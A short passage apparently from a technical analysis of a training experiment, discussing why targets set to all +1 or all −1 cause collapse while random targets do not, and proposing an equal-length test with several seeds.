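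The collapse when all coordinates are set to +1, or all to −1, is harder to explain. These targets are as long as the random-sign target at the same c, so their direction appears to matter. But a target with random values from 0 to 1 has a cosine of about 0.87 with the all +1 target, with or without the weights, and did no comparable damage. It is only 58% as long at the same c (own calculations), so the all-ones direction may become destructive only beyond a certain length. Training toward all three targets at equal lengths, with several seeds for the random ones, would test this.
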